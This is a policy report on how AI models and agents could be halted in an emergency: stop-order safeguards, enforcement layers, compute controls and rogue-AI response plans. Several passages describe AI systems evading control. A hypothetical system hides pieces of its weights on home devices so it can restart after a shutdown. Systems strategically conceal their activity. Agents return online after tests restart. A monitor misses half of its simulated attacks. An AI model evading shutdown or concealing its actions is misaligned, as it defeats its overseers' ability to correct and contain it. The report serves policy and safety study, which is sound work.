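| AI Emergency Button Act, blocked in the Senate in September 2026 | Developers | None reported | Advanced models sold in the United States; reports don't cover downloaded copies | The company itself |

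## Deciding to stop: evidence, cost and misuse of the power

Even if H.R. 9917 became law, developers and officials would still have to decide when to use the switch. People who could stop a model often don't, sometimes because they doubt the danger is real and sometimes because stopping the model would hurt customers who rely on it.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

The best evidence on how often people stop harmful AI systems is Perez's study of the AI Incident Database. Perez took a May 2026 copy with 1,480 incidents and set aside 80 to develop rules for classifying them. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400 from their reports, recording whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental. Where the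 models disagreed, he decided the case himself or applied rules he had fixed in advance.

In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nobody stopped the system. The other 241 ended in these ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
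| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical control inside the system | 32 |

Perez doesn't count a withdrawal that comes after the harm is over. In 2016 a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then continued its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez counts the case as no stop. The 80% therefore includes some brief accidents that were over before anyone could react.

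In 340 of the 972 incidents, someone had a way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but by Perez's count 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority for it and 126 lacked the technology. One of his examples of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. American courts used it for years after critics had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, and no institution had the job of suspending it.

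The distinction between an unused stop and a missing one is unclear. If a company could switch off its own system but no law required it to, a coder could reasonably choose either, and the two models disagreed on 273 of the 972 incidents. Under Perez's rules, most of the unresolved cases count as unused stops.

The finding about missing authority depends heavily on another rule. Perez had the models treat deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, and Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Without those cases, there would be 175 legal gaps and 126 technical ones, a much smaller majority. For agents, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases, but 23 of the 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. The study therefore provides little evidence about agents like the ones OpenAI was testing in July.

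The coding was also uneven, as the models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed, he overruled them in five. The database also misses many successful stops, because people rarely report harms that were prevented. The main result is more reliable than the details, since deciding the contested cases the other way would raise the share of incidents without a stop to about 86%.

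### What a stop costs

A developer that withdraws a popular model risks losing subscribers. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT, with no transition period (Willison, 2025). Users protested, and some cancelled their subscriptions. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying users. Altman later wrote that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work "was a mistake" (quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*).

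The August episode shows how quickly users can make a developer restore a withdrawn model, even when they have a newer one to use. But that removal was part of a product launch, and a company with evidence of serious danger would find it easier to refuse.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, this time with 15 days' notice. By then, according to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, though that is still a lot of people on a service with hundreds of millions of users. Fortune (2026) reported that some were setting up their own version through OpenAI's service for developers, where the model remained available. OpenAI could wait six months for most users to move on, which it could not do with a dangerous model.

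Suspending a model can disrupt the organizations that depend on it. After the June suspension, the law firm Steptoe warned that a team that had standardized on one model could lose access to it indefinitely and without notice. Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on June 18 that businesses, public agencies and researchers had come to rely on frontier models. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), lists healthcare and critical infrastructure among the sectors using them. In August, five senators asked the administration how it would avoid disrupting infrastructure operators (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

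Neither letter includes an example of a hospital or utility that failed when a model went offline, or an estimate of how many would. The June suspension was a poor test because Fable 5 was so new. Essential services clearly rely on AI more and more, but there is little public evidence of how badly they would fail in a sudden shutdown.

Computer security provides a clearer example. The senators wrote that during the July attack, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model for its investigation because American models refused too much of the work. Safeguards meant to stop hackers were already hindering the company they had attacked. If officials had also withdrawn the Chinese model that weekend, the company would have had even less help.

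Preparation can make stopping a model less disruptive. Perez points out that American rules require hospitals, banks and power companies to have emergency plans, but none requires an organization to be able to deliver its services without AI. He proposes requiring these organizations to be able to provide a defined minimum of service without it, such as triaging patients, authorizing payments or supplying water. They would have to pay for staff and training they might never need, but officials could then order a shutdown with less fear of causing a second emergency.

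### False alarms and missed dangers

A simple calculation shows when a stop is worth its cost. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *H* the harm that stopping now would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of stopping. A stop is cheaper than waiting when:

p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H

Suppose that withdrawing a model for two days would cost its developer and customers $50 million, and that leaving it running for those two days would cause $2 billion of harm if the danger is real. Withdrawing it is worth it if the danger is more than 2.5% likely to be real ($50 million ÷ $2 billion), so a stop can be worthwhile even when the alarm is probably false.

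A milder option is to throttle the model, which costs $5 million and prevents 80% of the harm, leaving $400 million of harm if the danger is real. The table gives the expected cost of each choice.

| Chance that the danger is real | Keep running | Throttle | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2 million | $5.4 million | $50 million |
| 1% | $20 million | $9 million | $50 million |
| 10% | $200 million | $45 million | $50 million |
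| 50% | $1 billion | $205 million | $50 million |

With these figures, throttling has the lowest expected cost when the chance of disaster is between about 0.3% and 11%. This supports the argument in *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) that officials need an option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Lieu would restrict a model first and shut it down only if milder measures weren't enough. That order makes sense when the evidence is weak, but if the chance of disaster is 50%, trying the milder measure first would be an expensive mistake.

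The person deciding may not bear all these costs. Suppose the developer would lose $30 million from the stop and expects to pay only $300 million of the $2 billion in harm. Stopping then saves the developer money only if the chance of danger is above 10%. If the chance is 5%, the developer does better financially by leaving the model running, although stopping it would be better for society. An official has an incentive to stop a model too readily, because voters may blame the official for a disaster, while the developer and its customers pay for an unnecessary stop.

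False alarms also do harm that the formula leaves out. If officials stopped a model every time the chance of danger reached 2.5%, as many as 39 of every 40 stops could be unnecessary. After a few false alarms, staff would take the next alert less seriously, and customers might move to models that nobody could withdraw.

The hardest number to estimate is *p*. OpenAI would have lost little by stopping the test on June 27, but its on-call staff advised against it, presumably because they thought the danger was small. When aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, investigators had not finished their work, but the evidence was stronger because two of the planes had already crashed. The developer of a new AI model usually has the best evidence, but as Perez notes, it also has financial and reputational reasons to keep the model running. Officials who rely on the developer's estimate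 will therefore tend to stop the model too late, though they may be guessing if they ignore it.

### Was the June order political?

Whoever can halt a model also has power over everyone who relies on it. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) describes a choice between companies with huge commercial incentives and governments that might make high-stakes decisions in secret.

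Critics accused the Trump administration of using the June order to punish Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the suspicion that officials weren't seriously worried about the model and wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted that a judge had already found that the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic appeared designed to punish it. Soon after the June order, Just Security noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, which encouraged speculation that it had singled out Anthropic.

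Some officials' remarks made this worse. Axios' *They screwed us* takes its title from an administration official's complaint about Anthropic and reports that the administration viewed a security expert the company had brought in as a "radical Democrat." A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested the dispute might be mainly a matter of fixing the company's attitude.

The administration denied any political motive. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated and that "our hands were tied." A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said Anthropic could have avoided the controls by taking the government's concerns more seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix a problem. Kessler, the export control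 chief, told the House committee that assessing frontier models is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, S&P Global reported.

OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration, so the delay of GPT-5.6 two weeks later gives the administration's denial some support. The public evidence doesn't settle the motive, but it shows that officials judged Anthropic partly by its manner. A developer's response to a warning is relevant if the developer ignores a real fault, but whether its executives get along with officials has no bearing on how dangerous the model is.

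An order can also give officials leverage they didn't originally seek. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary process for new releases. A person quoted by Axios expected the order to have the same effect, saying that companies "will not screw with the White House."

### The case for deference

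In a real emergency, officials may hold classified evidence they can't quickly share. A hacking campaign can do permanent damage, while a developer can restore a model the day after taking it down. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thought the evidence against Fable 5 was worthless but still argued that the White House deserves some deference when it asserts an emergency. In thezvi's view, Anthropic should have taken the model down first and argued afterward.

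This is a good argument for a stop lasting a day or two. It weakens as the harm to customers grows and officials have time to check their evidence. Thezvi also suggested a way to test the claim about Fable 5. The test would use real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos could exploit but other public models could not. Someone who did not know where the flaw was would try to attack the software using Fable 5 and the reported bypass. If the attack succeeded, it would show that the bypass gave attackers something new. A few failures would not prove the model safe, but they would make a long suspension harder to justify.

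Anthropic had accepted the general principle days before the June order, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions." The newsletter *Did Anthropic Ask For This?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes this passage and concludes that Anthropic did ask for the order. But Amodei had asked for outside assessment and limits on the power, and the order included neither.

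### Reasons, time limits, review and restart

Perez proposes that Congress let an agency order cloud companies and other infrastructure providers to interrupt dangerous agents, and that every order include safeguards. The table compares these safeguards with the June letter and H.R. 9917.

| Safeguard | June 2026 letter | H.R. 9917 | Perez's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | No specific security finding disclosed | DHS must find that a covered incident has occurred | Every order states its reasons |
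| Time limit | "Until further notice" | None | Expires after a short period unless the agency shows again that it is necessary |
| Review | Narrow grounds for a lawsuit | Reconsideration by DHS, then the federal appeals court | Prompt review for those affected |
| Restart | No conditions announced | No conditions | The order names the conditions and who certifies them |

When officials give their reasons for stopping a model, the company can answer the accusation and outsiders can see whether similar models get similar treatment. The five senators asked the administration how it would distinguish an isolated jailbreak or a fixable weakness from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that officials finished their framework for frontier models in early August but declined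 to publish it. Officials may need to keep the details of an attack secret, but they could still publish the standard they apply.

An expiry date makes officials justify keeping a model offline. An order that expired every three days would have needed five renewals, each with fresh evidence, to last the 18 days until Lutnick lifted the licence requirement. But a missed deadline could put a dangerous model back in service. Renewals could also become routine, though a court hearing at the first one would guard against that without delaying the original stop.

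Ordinary court review is too slow to be the only protection. H.R. 9917 sets no deadline for the appeals court, so a company could win long after its customers had left. A judge could examine classified evidence in private, but would probably need an independent technical expert to assess it.

Restart conditions would have been especially useful in June. The four House members asked Lutnick what Anthropic had to do to regain access and who would decide. If the letter had included a test for the repaired safeguards, the company could have started working toward it that night. Officials won't always know at first what would fix a problem, but they could set the conditions within a few days.

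These safeguards apply only to formal orders. The senators also asked what legal authority officials have to request changes to a model informally, under threat of export controls, and how they record those requests. An official could ask a developer to change how its model answers questions about an election, and the developer might agree to avoid a shutdown. There would be no order to challenge, and users might never learn why the answers had changed. A duty to record such requests and disclose them later would make them riskier for officials, but both sides could still keep the conversation off the record.

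## Whether any single layer can enforce a halt

Even a well-justified order to stop a model has to reach everyone who controls it. For a widely used model, that means several companies and probably some people nobody can identify.

The table gives estimates of what each layer could do once it has decided to act and knows which model or agent to stop. "Alone" means the layer needs nobody else's cooperation, and "with help" means someone else has to do part of the work or identify the right machines. The times are rough and based on real cases where they exist.

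| Layer | Copies the developer hosts | Copies a cloud partner hosts | One customer's licensed copies | All downloaded copies | One operator's agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Alone; hours | With help; hours | With help; days | No | With help; minutes to hours |
| Cloud company | With help; hours | Alone; hours | With help, on rented servers only; hours to days | No | With help, on rented servers only; hours |
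| Data center or power supplier | With help; about an hour per site | With help; about an hour per site | With help; hours to days | No | With help; hours |
| Customer | No | No | Alone; hours to days | No | Alone if it runs the agents; minutes to hours |
| Agent operator | No | No | No | No | Alone; minutes to hours |
| Government | With help; hours to days | With help; hours to days | With help; days to weeks | No | With help; hours to days |

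No single layer can enforce a halt alone in every case. A government has the widest reach but always needs help from others. Its fastest halt on record, in June, took about four and a half hours, and the company involved complied. An agent's operator can act fastest but can stop only its own agents. The developer can cut those agents off from its model within minutes, but it needs the operator's help to keep them from switching to another model.

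The column for downloaded copies looks hopeless because its standard is stopping every copy. Cloud companies could still stop the copies on their own servers within days if someone identified the accounts running them.

### An example with 100,000 instances

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 100,000 instances of a model are running when its developer decides to stop it.

| Who runs the instances | Number | Time to stop | Instance-hours after the decision |
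|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and cloud partners | 90,000 | 4 hours | 360,000 |
| Customers, on their own machines | 9,000 | 72 hours | 648,000 |
| People nobody can reach | 1,000 | Never | 720,000 in the first 30 days, then 24,000 a day |

After four hours, the developer could truthfully say it had stopped 90% of the instances. But those hosted instances account for only 21% of the instance-hours in the first month, and the 1% that nobody can reach account for 42%. After 42 days, that 1% has accumulated more instance-hours than all the others combined.

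Speeding up the fastest stop helps least here. Halving the time to stop hosted instances, to two hours, saves 180,000 instance-hours, while halving the time for customers saves 324,000. Better security that kept half of the unreachable copies from getting out would have saved 360,000 in the first month alone, as much as stopping every hosted instance instantly.

These totals wrongly treat all instances as equally dangerous. The unreachable copies may run slowly on poor hardware. If each did a tenth as much harm per hour as a hosted instance, their first month would be equivalent to only 72,000 hours of hosted use. But they may also belong to the people most determined to misuse the model. The four-hour stop would end an attack on hospitals by 50 instances if all 50 were hosted, but stopping the other 99,000 would achieve almost nothing if all 50 were out of reach.

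The example also assumes that the number of unreachable instances stays at 1,000. If it doubled every ten days, the instances would run for a combined 1.68 million hours in the first month.

### The case for controlling computing power

Computing power is the best candidate for a single layer that could enforce a halt, because every copy of a model, including a stolen one, needs it to run. Barnett and colleagues consider it the main point at which governments could intervene.

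The hardware needed to run a large model for thousands of agents usually sits in data centers, which are hard to hide because they are big and use a lot of electricity. Whoever can shut down those machines doesn't need the cooperation of the developer or the model. Barnett and colleagues say shutting down AI systems is "relatively technically straightforward" as long as the systems run only in data centers.

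The supply of chips is also easy to watch, because they are made in a few dozen advanced factories that are expensive, large and fragile. Barnett and colleagues describe a worldwide pause in making new AI chips as one option, and argue that rival countries could easily check whether each other's factories had stopped. A pause would not stop a model that was already running, but it would limit how many copies could run later.

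Controls on new chips could soon cover most of the world's computing power. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts from 2025 that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. If those forecasts hold, the chips that existed in 2025 will provide about 1% of the total in 2030.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adds that controls based on physical limits could work even against a system cleverer than the people trying to stop it. He suggests, for example, that people should be able to shut down energy infrastructure by hand. An open circuit breaker cuts the power whatever the model outputs, though the model might persuade someone to close it.

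### Foreign data centers, old chips and small models

A government can normally order a shutdown only in its own territory. If copies of a model are running in Virginia, Singapore and Shenzhen, an American order to data centers directly covers only the copies in Virginia. Gruetzemacher notes that stopping a system established in several countries would require either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. Cooperation is harder to get when each government suspects that the others will keep their models running.

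Chips already sold could remain a risk even if the growth forecasts are right. The 1% left over from 2025 would be all the AI computing power the world had that year, enough to run the leading models of the time. At the forecast rate, each year's delay in adding controls would also roughly triple the computing power that lacks them.

The most serious objection in the long run concerns small models. A capable model that fits on a gaming graphics card doesn't need a data center, and better algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed for a given ability. Barnett and colleagues say it isn't clear that anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely across personal computers.

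Barnett and colleagues consider restricting AI research as well as computing power. Governments might ban some work on algorithms, monitor researchers' computers, and track where key researchers are and whom they work for. Enforcement would then no longer depend on computing power alone, but it would restrict people's freedom much more. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand government authority over AI development, but argue that controlling dangerous AI after its release would be even more invasive.

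Even with these objections, controlling computing power could end large-scale use of a large model if governments cooperate. It would be much less effective against the last few copies, and it would not help against a small model on home computers.

### Plans for a halt across countries

Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, compared five plans for halting dangerous AI. They devised two of the plans and took the other three from earlier proposals.

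| Plan | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Last-minute Wake-up | Governments respond to an emergency, then monitor AI chips worldwide |
| Chip Production Moratorium | Countries stop making new AI chips |
| A Narrow Path | National laws and a treaty prevent superintelligence for 20 years, partly by licensing the use of computing power |
| Keep the Future Human | Chips enforce limits on computing power, and developers of the riskiest systems face greater legal liability |
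| Superintelligence Strategy | Countries deter each other's most destabilizing AI projects by threatening sabotage, and keep chips and weights from rogue groups |

Of the five, Last-minute Wake-up is the most relevant to a deployed model because only it starts with an emergency that has already happened. The other four mainly aim to keep dangerous systems from being built. All five require substantial control over computing power.

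Barnett and colleagues list 35 technical measures. They rated 15 as ready to use, 12 as needing significant work, and eight as lacking even a working prototype. Most of the plans depend on at least one of those eight. The ratings are preliminary and cover only the technology. Periodic data center inspections count as ready, for instance, although no treaty lets inspectors into data centers in another country.

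### Stop duties at several sites

Perez's proposal is closer to existing law. He lists six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. He adds that the July attack revealed a seventh, the software store through which OpenAI's agents passed messages.

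A halt at any one of these sites can leave work continuing elsewhere, so Perez wants whoever controls each site to remain able to stop the work there and to do so when ordered. Everyone needed for a halt would also have to agree to a binding plan before deployment. The cloud company would then know in advance who would give it the order, and the developer would know whom to call there.

None of the laws Perez surveyed provides for a halt at several sites at once. The EU's AI Act mostly sets out who must tell whom. For example, the supplier of a high-risk system has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days in some of the worst cases, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

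The EU law can move responsibility away from the company best able to act. A business that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it replaces the company that built the system as its legal provider, even if that company still runs the model. The original company has to give the new provider information and reasonable technical access, but mainly to help the new provider show that the system complies with the law.

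Companies can cooperate without a law requiring it, as they did against the Conficker worm, malicious software that began to spread in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organizations that manage web addresses worked together to contain it, but a participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do." Perez considers it precarious to rely on voluntary cooperation for AI because global AI governance is so fragmented. He is probably right about emergencies, when there may be no time to persuade a reluctant company.

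More stopping points also give impostors more chances to send a false order. Perez therefore wants each site to use a system the agent can't alter to check who sent an order and whether the sender is authorized to give it.

Several layers are also less reliable than they look if they all depend on the same monitoring. Axios reports on a test of Anthropic's monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, in which the monitoring had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. It missed 20 of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight all ten times. If it had had an independent 50% chance of catching an attack on each trial, it would have missed a given attack all ten times only about once in 1,000. A cloud company that relied on the same monitoring would have missed the same 20 attacks as the developer, so a second layer needs its own way of detecting problems.

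### Emergency exercises and response plans

RAND, an American research organization, has tested how US officials might respond to AI agents that nobody controls. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, beginning in spring 2025, of a two-hour exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers.

The exercise opened with a cyberattack of unknown origin that had hit vehicles, robots, and water and power systems and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world.

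Participants in every run wanted to shut down the affected systems selectively, but they thought the government's ability to do so was poor. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or how to turn them off without causing further harm. They also expected to need help from the companies that make and run the systems, including some abroad. They wanted a response plan written before any crisis, and said the United States had not done the necessary thinking.

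Participants spent much of the discussion on who had launched the attack. If it was China, they favored preparing for further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. The government could hardly do both, so participants asked for faster ways to trace an attack and a private channel to Beijing set up in advance. They also identified steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised.

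Current and former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts filled the rest. The scenario also assumed that the agents had already spread, so the exercise can't show how likely that is. It is better evidence that officials would lack a plan, because participants with direct experience of government couldn't name one. Officials may have written one since 2025.

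Other work has begun to fill in parts of such a plan. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also from RAND, urges governments to improve the security of model weights and work with developers on safer design. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs on a scale up to level 5. At level 4, incidents are widespread, several warning signs appear in the same case, or a system strategically conceals what it is doing. At level 5, corrections no longer work and few ways to contain the system remain, so officials who waited until then to call the cloud companies would be too late.

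Gruetzemacher's framework is more specific about what to shut down. He sorts responses into three classes:

| Class | What authorities would restrict |
|---|---|
| 0 | Individual systems, up to a single data center |
| 1 | Groups of data centers, parts of the network, or autonomous robots |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure on a wide scale, including power and factories |

He would also respond differently to accidents and to systems that resist. When agents interact too fast for people to follow, he favors automatic circuit breakers like those that pause a falling stock market, because they act quickly and people can reset them after checking what went wrong. Against a system that is trying to avoid a shutdown, he favors deliberate steps of increasing severity. More senior officials would approve each step, and nobody would reverse it until they had confirmed that the danger was over.

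Gruetzemacher wants tampering with an automatic breaker to disconnect the system. This prevents a rogue system from disabling the breaker unnoticed, but it also gives an attacker an easy way to cause an outage. That risk is tolerable for one group of agents but not for a national power grid, and he generally opposes automatic breakers for Class 2.

Containing a system also doesn't eliminate it, since restoring power or network access may restart any stored copies that survive. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that hides pieces of its weights on home devices, along with a program that reassembles them once the news reports that the emergency has ended. This scenario is speculative, but OpenAI met a simpler version of the problem in July, when its agents returned to the internet within a day of the tests restarting.

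### Last-resort measures and their costs

If an AI system had spread worldwide and threatened the survival of governments or large numbers of people, officials might consider measures they would otherwise rule out. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three such measures that the United States might try without other countries' agreement.

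| Measure | What it might achieve | Assessed costs and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space | Damage to electronics and power grids over a wide area | Severe damage to infrastructure, a risk of nuclear retaliation, and uncertain effects on equipment inside buildings |
| Shutting down the global internet | Less communication between copies and slower spread | Disruption to finance, public safety and other essential services; little prospect of cutting every connection |
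| Releasing other AI programs to hunt the system or take up its computing power | More targeted removal or obstruction | Nobody has shown that it would work, and people could lose control of the new programs too |

Using electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions to disable the computers looks like the worst option. Vermeer estimates that it would take about 150 explosions to produce strong pulses over just a tenth of the world's land. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Ordinary building materials might still protect many of the computers, and the damage to power grids could leave people less able to fight the AI system.

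An internet shutdown would require control over many organizations in several countries. The internet has so many alternative routes that Vermeer considers a complete physical disconnection infeasible in the time available. A partial shutdown might slow the system's spread, but copies already running on local machines would survive. The people trying to remove them would also have to coordinate without the internet.

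Widespread power cuts would more reliably stop machines without backup supplies, but would do enormous harm. Gruetzemacher expects that Class 2 measures could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. He would reserve them for an imminent loss of human control over society. He requires verification, but this might not be possible in time because a system that dangerous could interfere with the evidence.

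These assessments overlap because Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper and builds on it. Neither tested any of the measures, most of which can't be tested safely. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, so the paper's pessimistic conclusions don't cover ordinary data center shutdowns. Vermeer suggests that if officials know which machines to target, cutting power to a group of data centers or a region would probably be better than a nuclear pulse.

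Agreements reached before a crisis would make such local action much more practical. Vermeer argues that countries and companies that had already planned together could shut down particular systems quickly, and the United States would have less need to attempt something drastic on its own. Gruetzemacher also recommends strengthening food and medicine supplies and adding backup power. If these measures made a shutdown less harmful, officials might be willing to order one before the system had spread too far to contain.
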